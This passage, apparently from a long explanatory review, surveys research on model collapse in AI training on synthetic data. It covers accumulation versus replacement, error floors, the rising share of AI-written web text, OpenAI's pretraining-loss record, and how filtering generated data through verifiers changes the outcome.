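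The proof assumes that the model family is the right one for the data, that the inputs come from a known, fixed distribution, and that every round adds the same amount of data. Dey and Donoho point out that the last layer of a language model has the required form, because it is a logistic model on top of features computed by the earlier layers. But pretraining also changes those features, which the theorem doesn't cover. In their tests on image features from four pretrained networks, the accumulate runs still got worse, though more slowly than the replace runs. They stopped the fitting early for lack of computing power, which may have contributed to the decline.

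Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, took three kinds of model that Shumailov and colleagues had used to demonstrate or analyse collapse and ran them under accumulation. For a bell curve, they found an exact formula for how much of the original variance survives on average after infinitely many rounds:

$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples per round. With 100 samples, the answer is 98.4%, compared with zero under replacement.

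They also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of good responses to instructions. The largest model is more than 200 times the size of the one in the *Nature* experiment. Over ten generations, the loss on real examples rose in the replace runs and stayed under control in the accumulate runs.

Their remaining case, kernel density estimation, is an exception. It places a small bump of probability on every data point and adds the bumps together. Sampling from the result means picking a data point and shifting it at random, so the samples are a little more spread out than the data. Kazdan and colleagues prove that if the width of the bumps is fixed, the error eventually grows without limit even when data accumulates, though very slowly. If the bumps get narrower as data accumulates, which is how statisticians normally set them, the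 error stays bounded.

The exception shows that the $1/i^2$ argument fails when every generation errs in the same direction. Independent noise partly cancels from round to round, but these errors don't, so each enters with weight $1/i$ and their sum grows like $\log n$. The face autoencoders' slowly rising error might have a similar cause, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues left it unexplained.

### A fixed training budget

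If data accumulates and each round adds as much as the first, the hundredth model has to train on a hundred times as much data as the first model. To reduce the compute this takes, Kazdan and colleagues tried keeping all the data but training each model on a random sample of constant size. They tested this on five tasks, including pretraining on TinyStories. The error was always higher than under full accumulation and lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. Dey and Donoho simulated the same scheme over 100 generations and saw an apparent plateau, but they could not tell whether the error had really stopped growing.

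Even when error is bounded, it can still be much higher than the error from clean data. In a separate fine-tuning test, Kazdan and colleagues found that once they had more than about 1,000 real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always made the model worse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the safe share of synthetic data has an upper limit that depends on the task.

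### How little outside data is enough?

With a fixed budget, the number of real examples in each training sample keeps falling. A sample of 10,000 contains about 100 real examples in round 100 and about one in round 10,000. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025; published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026) studies a loop with nearly as little real data.

Their loop discards old data. In every round, the model generates $M$ samples, the researchers add $m$ from an outside source, and the next model learns from the mixture. The models are again exponential families, fitted by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. With no outside samples, such a loop always collapses, just as repeated resampling eventually leaves a single item. But adding one outside sample per round can prevent this, however large $M$ is.

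It seems odd that one sample could matter among a million. The explanation is that a larger $M$ weakens both forces equally. One outside sample moves the estimate by an amount proportional to $1/M$, and the random error in each round has a variance also proportional to $1/M$. Over $M$ rounds, both add up to something that doesn't depend on $M$. Jangjoo and colleagues derive the long-run probability of finding the model at parameters $\theta$:

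$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-2m\,D(q\,\|\,\theta)}$$

The term $D(q\,\|\,\theta)$ measures how far the model is from the outside source $q$, and $M$ does not appear at all.

The formula also shows that one real sample per round helps little. Suppose the model only estimates how often a fair coin lands heads. With $m$ fresh flips of the real coin in each round, the estimate keeps fluctuating, with the same long-run variance as an estimate from $2m+1$ real flips. With a hundred fresh flips per round, it typically stays within about 0.04 of the true value. With one, it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The loop has still escaped collapse in the mathematical sense, because it never gets permanently stuck on heads or tails, but it is a poor model of the coin.

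King's College London announced in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) that one outside data point could prevent collapse "in all cases". Jangjoo and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself, writing that the effect depends on the model and the outside source, and that large neural networks operate in a very different regime from the one they analysed. The outside sample also has to be included in every round. According to King's College London, the researchers saw similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and hope to test larger networks next.

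### Bounded error is not improvement

These results undermine a premise of the argument against self-improving AI, that nothing in the loop prevents the decay. Storing old data is cheap, and an AI running its own training could do it as easily as a person could.

Keeping the original data gives no reason to expect the loop to improve the model. In the regression example, test error climbs from the first model's level towards 1.645 times that level, so the first model is the best. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) explains why by comparing the process to bootstrapping, which resamples the same dataset many times. All the synthetic data descends from one fixed batch of real data, so it can't contain more information about the world than that batch did. It can still help a learner that hasn't extracted everything from the original batch, as with the TinyStories models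 that needed more training steps, but those gains run out.

A loop can gain if new real data arrives in every round, as in the fresh-data loop that Alemohammad and colleagues tested. Hengzhi He and colleagues calculated how to weight the data in such a loop when earlier real batches are no longer available. If each round has equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the best weight for the real data is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. When the task is to estimate a simple average, this weight reduces the long-run error to about 62% of the error from using the newest real batch alone. A developer who could keep every real batch would do better still, because the error would keep shrinking towards zero.

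## What damage remains when real and generated data are mixed?

Developers enlarge a training set to get a better model, so they want more than a limit on its error. Synthetic data can stop a model from improving even when much of the training set is real.

### An error floor

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) analyses a single round of training with linear regression, the same kind of model as in the accumulation theorem. Some training examples have correct outputs plus noise. The rest have outputs computed from a slightly wrong set of coefficients, as if a flawed model had labelled them. The inputs follow the same distribution in both groups, so an example's input doesn't reveal its source.

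Let $s$ be the synthetic share of the data and $c^2$ the flawed model's own error, meaning the average squared gap between its predictions and the truth. With $n$ examples in total and many examples for each of the $d$ coefficients, the new model's error is roughly

$$\text{Error} \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + s^2c^2$$

The first term is ordinary sampling error, which falls towards zero as the dataset size $n$ grows. The second term doesn't contain $n$, so if the synthetic share stays fixed, the model settles between the right coefficients and the wrong ones, and more data of the same mixture won't bring it closer to the right ones. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse and write that as little as one synthetic example in a thousand can cause it.

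That figure concerns only whether an error floor exists, and the floor's height depends on the share of synthetic data. With one synthetic example in a thousand, the floor is a millionth of the flawed teacher model's squared error, so it would not matter until the new model's error had fallen nearly that low. With 10% synthetic data the floor is a hundredth of the teacher's error, and with 50% it is a quarter. A model trained on a half-and-half mixture therefore reaches its floor quickly, while a few synthetic examples would probably never matter.

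The researchers also trained GPT-2 models on BabiStories, a remake of the TinyStories collection, with synthetic shares from 0.1% to 100%. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement that normally comes with more data. The researchers expected improvement to level off eventually, but the experiment did not show this. In much larger pretraining runs, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of training on synthetic text is not necessarily harmful.

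Mixed data may harm language models less than linear regression. In the regression problem, the same input comes with two conflicting answers, so the model has to compromise, whereas a language model can learn that its corpus contains two kinds of document. If a share $s$ of the documents is synthetic, a perfect model of the mixture still gives every human document at least $1-s$ times its true probability. Its loss on the whole document therefore rises by at most $-\log(1-s)$. If half the corpus is synthetic, that limit is 0.69 nats, spread over perhaps a thousand tokens. Real models are not perfect, but the calculation suggests that the remaining damage depends heavily on whether the model can distinguish the two sources.

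The finding on model size also has conditions. In the theory, larger models suffer more from poor synthetic data until they have enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, after which extra size can help. In a test with GPT-2 models of 12, 18 and 24 layers, trained only on synthetic stories, the larger models had lower loss up to about 10 billion training tokens, and the smaller ones did better after about 30 billion. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* states only that larger models are more prone to amplify collapse, and omits the cases where they do better.

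### What missing rare items cost

*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from much the same group, explains where a plateau might come from. It starts from scaling laws, the observed rule that a model's error falls as a power of the amount of training data. Its model is a long list of facts or skills in which item $i$ occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-\beta}$. The learner gets an item right once it has seen it, and wrong until then. After $T$ real examples, its error is proportional to $T^{-(1-1/\beta)}$. With $\beta = 3/2$, the error falls as $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

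Now suppose a generator learned from $T_0$ real examples and a successor learns from $T$ examples of the generator's output. The generator cannot supply items it never saw, so the successor's error is roughly

$$\text{Error} \approx T^{-(1-1/\beta)} + T_0^{-(1-1/\beta)}$$

Once $T$ is well above $T_0$, more generated data barely helps. A generator trained on a million examples can produce a billion, but its successor gains little from most of them. If each generation learns only from the one before, the second term grows in proportion to the number of generations.

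Sometimes generation thins the tail without cutting it off, for example when sampling at a low temperature. The error then keeps falling as data is added, but more slowly. If the tail exponent $\beta$ is 3/2 for the real data and 2 for the synthetic data, halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of eight.

Even a small share of new real data eventually ends the plateau. In this model, the error stays flat until the training set contains about as many real examples as the generator learned from. If the generator learned from a million real examples and 2% of the new data is real, the plateau lasts until the training set reaches about 50 million examples. After that, the error falls at its usual rate, but only the real examples contribute to the decline. Synthetic data helps at the start, when real examples are scarce, and contributes almost nothing later.

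Adding rare real examples can remove the plateau only if they start at almost exactly the level of rarity where the generator's coverage ends. If they include only much rarer items, the gap in between remains and the plateau persists.

This clean recovery happens only when every question has one right answer. Ordinary text allows many continuations, and a model that learns the mixture will always differ somewhat from the real distribution. Dohmatob and colleagues found that in this case the plateau becomes a gentler S-shaped curve.

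To test the theory, the researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers. With correct data, the networks learned new divisors in bursts. With only synthetic data, they never learned some of them. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, on about 2.2 million passages from Wikipedia articles. They set both the temperature and the nucleus setting to 0.9 when generating text, which would have made unlikely words rarer in every round. The first generation of synthetic text was still useful, but the second was much less so. Mixing in 2% of the original data reduced the damage considerably.

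### One error curve, two questions

All of this is consistent with the accumulation theorem. The table compares the error at selected rounds of the regression loop under the accumulate regime with the error of models that receive the same total amount of data, all of it real. Errors are multiples of the first model's error and assume large batches.

| Round | Accumulate loop | Same amount of data, all real | Accumulate error divided by real-data error |
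|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 0.1 | about 16 |
| 100 | 1.635 | 0.01 | about 164 |
| 1,000 | 1.644 | 0.001 | about 1,644 |

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found that error does not grow without limit when each round's generated data is added to the existing real and generated data. But Dohmatob and colleagues compared models trained in the loop with one trained only on real data, and found that the loop falls further behind every round.

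The right comparison depends on what data the developer could have used instead. If more human text is available, the sensible comparison is with models trained only on human text, because every synthetic batch used in its place makes the next model worse. If the human text has run out, nobody can train those models, and the sensible comparison is with the first model.

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, adopt that last standard. They count a loop as collapsed if its long-run error is higher than the first model's, so the accumulate loop, which avoids collapse by Gerstgrasser's definition, collapses by theirs. They too find that a loop needs new real data to improve, but the real share of the data can shrink. In one of their examples, the real share of the data in round $t$ shrinks like $1/t$ while the dataset grows like $t^2$, so the number of new real examples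 per round keeps rising and the error goes to zero. If the dataset cannot grow and each round mixes 10% new real data with 90% output from the latest model, the error settles at about 5.3 times the first model's.

### The dispute over definitions

*Position*, by Rylan Schaeffer and three co-authors, sorts its eight definitions of model collapse into three broad families. The first is about average error, where a paper may count as collapse a sharp rise, any rise, or only a rise without limit. The second is about changes in the shape of the distribution, including shrinking variety, lost tails, clusters that vanish or merge, and invented items that the real data would never contain. The third is a change in the scaling law, so that more data helps less than it should.

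These failures can have separate causes even within one experiment. In the repeated bell-curve fits, the spread shrinks and the distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and his co-authors point out that the distance grows because the centre of the curve drifts away, not because the spread shrinks.

They then ask which failures are likely when companies pretrain large models. They assume that computing power, data quantity and data quality all increase, and that synthetic data is added to the existing data while the real share falls. Under those conditions, they don't expect average error to rise catastrophically or without limit. But they expect some rare items and clusters to disappear, though they can't say how many or how fast, and they think scaling laws may change. Schaeffer and Joshua Kazdan, another of the four, also worked on the accumulation experiments, so this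 conclusion is not an independent check on that research.

For a learner that copies frequencies, the expected number of generations before only one item remains is proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy, a measure of variety. By one estimate, people could train trillions of models on today's text collections before noticing this kind of collapse. But losing all variety is the most extreme outcome, and the image generators in the early experiments decayed far faster than frequency copying predicts.

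One can accept most of *Position* and still worry about the remaining harm. A limit on average error offers little protection to rare items, because an item that occurs once in a million documents barely affects the average. Schaeffer and his co-authors note that nobody had yet connected the other definitions of collapse to how data accumulates. A developer who pays for ten times as much data also can't use a guarantee against runaway error to predict how much better the model will be. These objections offer much less support for the popular claim that synthetic data will make future models useless, because the mixing experiments found slower progress and lost skills, which are far less severe.

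### Weighting and ordering the data

A developer can give synthetic data less weight if it is less reliable. Dohmatob and colleagues argue in *Strong Model Collapse* that this cannot generally remove the error floor, while He and colleagues prove that unweighted mixing is never the best choice in a loop with fresh real data. The two papers analyse different errors. In He's loop, the previous model's errors are random, and larger samples reduce them. In Dohmatob's analysis, the flawed teacher has a fixed error that remains however much of its output is used.

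A simple calculation shows what weighting can do about a fixed error. Let $E$ be the error of a model trained only on real data, and combine it with the flawed model by giving the latter weight $w$. If the two models' errors are independent, the combined error is

$$(1-w)^2E + w^2c^2$$

The best weight is $w = E/(E+c^2)$, which gives an error of $Ec^2/(E+c^2)$. When the two models are equally accurate, combining them halves the error. When the real-data model's error is a hundredth of the other's, combining them reduces it by only about 1%. The floor disappears if the developer keeps lowering the weight as real data comes in, but by then the synthetic data contributes almost nothing. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) derives a similar trade-off for another type of regression, where test error falls and then rises as the synthetic share increases.

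Weighting real and synthetic data differently requires the developer to know which examples are synthetic. He et al. suggest watermarks and statistical detection to identify them. This is harder for text collected from the web than for deliberate self-training, where the developer can label data as the model produces it.

The order of training can matter too. Li and Zou (2026) studied models that learn in small steps, one example at a time, in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*. Shuffling real and synthetic examples together produced the error floor. Training on all the synthetic examples first and the real ones afterwards avoided it, because enough real data corrects the bias left by the first stage. The synthetic stage then provides a starting point for training on real data, which may be better or worse than starting from nothing.

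Dohmatob and colleagues had each new model relabel the synthetic examples for the next. This restored the normal rate of improvement, but the models still did worse than one trained on only the real half of the data.

### From generalising to copying

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, found a kind of damage that average error and variance can both miss. They ran a replace loop with a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and measured how far each generated image was from the most similar image in the training set. When the loop started with 32,768 photographs, the early models produced new images, but after several rounds later ones could only copy their training images. This happened sooner with smaller datasets, and with 1,024 photographs even the first model mostly copied.

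The training set stayed the same size throughout a run, but its images bunched into tight clusters. Their overall spread stayed fairly stable, so variance is a poor measure of this change. A model has little to generalise from when its training images are near-duplicates.

Shi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the entropy of the training set and the logarithm of their novelty score. Part of that correlation must come from the measurements themselves, since both rely on distances between neighbouring images. In a tightly clustered dataset, even a faithful new sample will be close to an old one. The side-by-side pictures of copies are more convincing, and so is the finding that choosing varied, high-entropy subsets from a pool of real and earlier synthetic images slowed the shift towards copying and improved image quality.

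This would be a serious defect in a system that had to supply its successor with new ideas, because low error on familiar data could hide it. But the evidence comes from image models, and a proof or program can be new even when it closely resembles earlier ones.

### Slow decay, a plateau or a slower climb

The consequences for a self-improving AI depend on which kind of damage dominates.

Kazdan and colleagues describe "slow and gradual" degradation in their runs with a fixed training budget. A loop that degrades this way can improve only if each round gains more from other sources than it loses from its training data. The total loss depends heavily on the number of rounds. A model that lost 1% of some ability per round would keep about 90% of it after ten rounds and 37% after a hundred, so the loss might matter little in a process that needed only a few large steps.

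If error plateaus, imitation would stop helping once the successor had learned roughly what it could from the generator. That rules out an intelligence explosion driven by imitation data alone, but it wouldn't undo improvements from other sources. The plateau can also move, because in both the regression model and the model of missing tails, its level depends on the generator's own error. Improving the generator through a better design or new real data would therefore lower the error at which its successor plateaus.

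Improvement could continue at a slower rate, but the same gain would take more resources. In the example with thinned tails, halving the error ten times would take about a thousand times as much data as it would with an intact tail. Whether a loop could still speed up would depend on how quickly it could increase its data and computing power or find better ways to use them.

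## Are today's large language models collapsing?

The replace experiments predict visible breakdown within a few generations, while the mixing experiments predict slower progress and the loss of rare items. Today's large language models have clearly not broken down. Even *Model Collapse*, a post warning about the effect on the blog The AI Downside (2026), describes current models as "not visibly falling apart". The milder damage is harder to rule out, because companies publish average scores and very little about their training data.

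### How much of the web is machine-written?

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured the spread of AI writing for the Pew Research Center in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They used Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive that many developers use as a source of training text. They drew 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots made between January 2021 and July 2026 and ran them through an AI detector. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. The share was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

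The 10% figure is more reliable than the 35% figure. According to the Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, so the 35% is based on at most about 1,500 pages, which are not a random subset of the web. But Dolezal and colleagues, using the Internet Archive, also found 35% for newly published websites. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed, and most of those were probably false positives.

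A developer who collected the whole web in July 2026 would have ended up with a share closer to 10% than 35%, because old pages stay online. The share also depends on which sites the developer collects. In the first half of 2026, the detector flagged about 9% of .com pages, 5% of .org pages and 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

In July 2026, about 90% of web pages showed no sign of AI. In the main language-model run by Shumailov and colleagues, by contrast, the previous model had written all the training text. When they kept 10% of the original data, the damage was minor. The AI Downside is therefore wrong to call the web's current state "the exact input condition the research warns about".

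The machine-written part of the web also comes from many companies' models. People supply those models with facts, edit the results and decide what to publish. This is a loose kind of selection. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) studied how models are affected by sharing one web in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* From the published papers on Llama, GPT and Microsoft's Phi models, they conclude that developers reuse old data and add newly collected text, and that the training data is best described as a limited sample of both.

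In a simple case of Vu and colleagues' regression model, five labs have equal amounts of private data and independent errors. At each update, every lab gives 65% of the weight to its original data and 35% to a very large pool of output from all five models. The gaps between the labs' estimates shrink to 65% of their original size and stay there, while each lab's average squared error falls to about 54% of what it was. Every lab therefore gains from the others' data, and their models become more alike. Vu and colleagues saw both effects in experiments with language models, which learned concepts missing from their own data while their performance on shared tasks converged.

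Errors that all the labs share would not cancel in this way. This is a concern because the training sets of GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi all included parts of Common Crawl.

Patel and Han (2026) found in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that newer collections of web text make better training data than older ones, the opposite of what we would expect if contamination were already ruining web text. They trained small models using combinations of public text collections and published model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. Improvements in the data over that period reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for improvements in the recipes. Better filtering and extraction produced part of the gain from data and may be hiding some damage from AI text. The tests were also fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions, which are poor at detecting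 the loss of rare knowledge.

### Synthetic text on purpose

Developers also add synthetic text to training data deliberately, and controlled experiments have tested this at a useful scale. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of text. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the synthetic text, either by rewriting web pages as clean encyclopedia-style prose or as questions and answers, or by writing new textbook chapters from keywords taken from the web. The textbook chapters are closer to the imitation loop because they take little from outside the model except their topics, whereas a rewrite can carry over the facts in its source.

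The researchers measured loss on a varied set of English texts held back from training.

| Synthetic text | Used alone, compared with web text | Mixed with web text | Best synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rewrites | No significant advantage | Better than web text alone; one-third and two-thirds synthetic perform similarly | About 30% |
| Question-and-answer rewrites | No significant advantage | Better than web text alone; one-third and two-thirds synthetic perform similarly | About 50% in small runs, falling towards 30% |
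| Textbook chapters | Notably worse | One-third synthetic overtakes web text after about 20 billion tokens; two-thirds stays worse | Often under 5% in small runs, higher in large ones |

With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewrites and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Kang and colleagues call their evidence on model collapse "mixed" because rewrites caused no degradation, while the textbook results followed the pattern predicted in the collapse papers.

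They also extrapolated to unlimited data and model size, where the error floor described by Dohmatob and colleagues should make any mixture perform worse than pure web text. In the fitted curves, the mixtures performed better. It would be unwise to rely on this result, because the same curves also put pure textbook text ahead of web text in the limit, although it did notably worse in the actual runs. The web text was also unfiltered, so rewriting it partly cleaned it, and the advantage might shrink against a well-filtered collection.

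Two other findings are less encouraging for a self-improvement loop. Synthetic text appeared less useful for larger models, and a better generator did not reliably produce better training data. Rewrites by a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters beat those by a 3-billion version, but a 70-billion version did no better than the 8-billion one, and its clean rewrites were consistently worse. All of these results cover a single generation, so they don't show what would happen in a tenth.

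Companies disclose much less about their own products. Vu and colleagues found that papers on models released after 2023 generally leave out the make-up of the training data. Microsoft's papers on its Phi series are an exception. They describe synthetic textbooks as a main ingredient, with filtered web text added in later versions. According to Kang and colleagues, the Phi-4 report credits this approach with better reasoning but acknowledges weaker factual grounding and a greater risk of invented facts. Meta has described a separate stage of training on synthetic reasoning data for Llama 4, between pretraining and the later reinforcement learning. These models work, so developers can use generated text heavily for at least a generation or two without causing collapse. But outsiders don't know how much of it goes into the leading models, so they can't tell how close any of them is to the shares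 at which Kang's mixtures stopped helping.

### The record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Pachocki argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of what AI systems can do comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of data, so progress on prediction is worth tracking directly. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code.

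GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since gone below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). That is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 equally likely tokens to 2.2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) shows that Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time.

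These curves fall, whereas they would rise if each generation of models predicted text worse than the one before. OpenAI's curve has fallen fastest in the period when the web contained the most AI text. This is good evidence that average performance has not decayed across recent generations.

On its own, the slow stretch of the chart before 2026 might seem to implicate synthetic data, because the error-floor theory predicts a plateau. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining loss, though almost three years separate them. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once, with computing power to spare. Nobody outside the company can confirm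 this, but it fits the timing, and more computing power alone would not have lowered an error floor set by bad data.

Raschka (2026) reads the chart in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* as support for that title, but would like to see it redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. That version would be more informative about collapse, because a company that spends ten times as much on each new model could lower its loss even if its data were getting worse, and a chart arranged by date cannot separate the two effects. The record also doesn't show how much of any model's training text was synthetic. If the share was small, the falling loss is little evidence about a loop in which it would be large.

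The measurement has weak points. The test set is small, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect comparisons across that change. The test material is also all code. If AI wrote some of it, models trained on AI-written code would predict it better for that reason alone.

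Average loss also changes very little when a model loses the tails of its distribution. Suppose a model gives a set of rare words a thousandth of their former probability, and that one token in 10,000 belongs to this set. The average loss rises by $\ln(1000)/10{,}000$, or about 0.0007. At the pace of 2026, OpenAI's general progress would offset that increase in less than two days.

### Signs of narrowing

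The web is becoming more uniform in style. Bestvater and colleagues counted how often several habits typical of AI writing appear on pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

| Feature | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Commas before the last item in a list | 34.0 | 51.1 | 55.5 |
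| Favourite AI words, such as "delve" and "tapestry" | 11.9 | 28.2 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

A model can develop these habits, and a narrow style, by learning only from human writing. The Pew researchers suggest that models overuse em dashes because journalism and academic prose, which are full of them, make up a large part of some training data. Model collapse would be a further step, in which new models learn the habits from older models' pages and exaggerate them. The table can't show whether that has happened, because a growing number of AI-written pages would produce the same rise even if the models hadn't changed. Two of the four habits became slightly less common in the latest half-year, which is not what a runaway loop would produce, but half a year is a short time.

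The synthetic text that Kang and colleagues made provides more direct evidence of lost variety, since it covered a slightly smaller range of words than the web text did. Words that were common in the test material but rare or missing in a training set, including some Danish and Turkish ones, caused high losses. Yet the web text, which had the widest coverage, did not give the best average score. A developer who picks the mixture with the lowest average loss may therefore unknowingly choose a collection that has already dropped some rare words.

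Model collapse has known warning signs that are fairly easy to monitor. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* lists rising probabilities for the most frequent tokens, fewer distinct phrases, flattening scaling curves, and an early drop in accuracy on rare names and subjects. A company could test every new base model on the same set of obscure facts and minority languages and publish the results beside the model's average loss.

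## How does filtering generated data change the outcome?

When generated data is filtered, the next model trains only on outputs that a verifier accepted, instead of imitating everything the previous model produced. Each decision to accept or reject can add information that the raw output lacks.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 54 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 87% of the accepted answers are right. If a new model trained on the accepted answers matches their accuracy, it is right 87% of the time, and a second round with the same verifier raises that to about 97%. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate leaves accuracy at 60%, however many answers it rejects.

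Write $\phi$ for the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer and $\psi$ for the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by the ratio of the two:

$$\text{odds}_{\text{after}} = \frac{\phi}{\psi}\times\text{odds}_{\text{before}}$$

In the example the ratio is 4.5, so the odds of a right answer go from 1.5 to 6.75 after one round and to about 30, or 97%, after two. A poor verifier also works, but more slowly. If it accepts 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, the loop needs 15 rounds to reach 97%.

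The calculation assumes that the successor reproduces the accepted data faithfully and that the verifier's error rates stay the same from round to round. The experiments below show that both assumptions can fail.

An unfiltered loop has no comparable force acting on it. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, give a short proof. Training moves a model's weights in the direction that makes each sample $y$ more probable, written $\nabla\log p(y)$. When the samples come from the model itself, those directions average out to nothing, because the probabilities must always add up to 1:

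$$\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla\log p(y) = \nabla\sum_y p(y) = 0$$

The model can still drift because of sampling noise or biased decoding. Sumit and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for several rounds on its own answers to 3,000 trivia questions. When they excluded the least likely tokens during sampling and trained on each answer twice, the entropy of the model's answers fell by 60% in four rounds. When they used exact sampling and trained on each answer once, the entropy stayed flat, though they ran that version only once.

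Now let the verifier accept output $y$ with probability $v(y)$, and let $A = \sum_y p(y)v(y)$ be the overall acceptance rate. The average direction for accepted samples is

$$\frac{1}{A}\sum_y p(y)\,v(y)\,\nabla\log p(y) = \frac{\nabla A}{A} = \nabla\log A$$

Training a model on the outputs a verifier accepts first raises the share of its outputs that the verifier accepts. The model becomes more accurate only to the extent that the verifier's approval correlates with accuracy.

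### How good does the verifier have to be?

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) works out when an imperfect verifier is good enough to prevent collapse. The paper defines collapse as any case where a model trained on synthetic data does worse than the model that generated the data.

Their theory covers a task with two possible labels. A generator labels a very large number of items and gets a share $p$ of them wrong. The verifier filters the labels with acceptance rates $\phi$ and $\psi$, and a simple linear classifier learns from the rest. With unlimited data, the classifier matches the best possible one whenever

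$$p < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

This is the same as $p\psi < (1-p)\phi$, which means most of the accepted labels are right. With the verifier from the earlier example, the generator could be wrong up to 82% of the time. Beyond that point, the classifier learns the opposite of the truth because most of the accepted labels are wrong.

The threshold is this sharp because random errors cancel when there are only two labels and unlimited data. For the same reason, the theorem requires no verifier if the generator is right more than half the time, so it can't explain why unfiltered data does harm. In simulations with limited data, the change was gradual, and one weak verifier gave better results with about 10,000 accepted examples than with more.

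Feng and colleagues trained a transformer to compute the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices, which ordinary software can calculate. After this model, the generator, learned from 200,000 solved examples, 20% of its answers were within 1% of the truth. The researchers then trained new models from scratch on the generator's answers for millions of new matrices. Without a verifier, the new models did worse than the generator even with 10 million examples. With an exact verifier that accepted only answers within 1% of the truth, accuracy nearly doubled.

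The researchers also tested verifiers that accepted every good answer and a fixed share of the bad ones. With 10 million examples, the new model overtook the generator when the verifier accepted roughly half of the bad answers, at which point only about a third of the accepted answers were good. Feng and colleagues connect this crossover with the threshold in their theorem, but the theorem would require most of the accepted answers to be good. The odds calculation fits this result better because it requires only that the accepted data be more accurate than the generator.

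The same experiment shows where the odds calculation is too optimistic. The exact verifier's data contained no bad answers, but the successor reached at most about 40% accuracy. The generator had made one attempt at each matrix, so the accepted set contained only matrices it could already handle, and the successor had to generalise from those to the rest.

The other large experiment was on news summaries, which have no exact right answer. Researchers trained Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, then used it to summarise every article in the collection. Randomly chosen machine summaries made worse training data than the same number of human ones. Even with more machine summaries, a new model only came close to the performance of the model that generated them.

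Choosing the machine summaries that shared the most words with the human versions worked best. A model trained on the top eighth of them beat one trained on all the human summaries. This is closer to an upper bound than to a practical method, because it requires a human summary of every article. The researchers also tested the models with the same word-overlap score, which favours this kind of selection.

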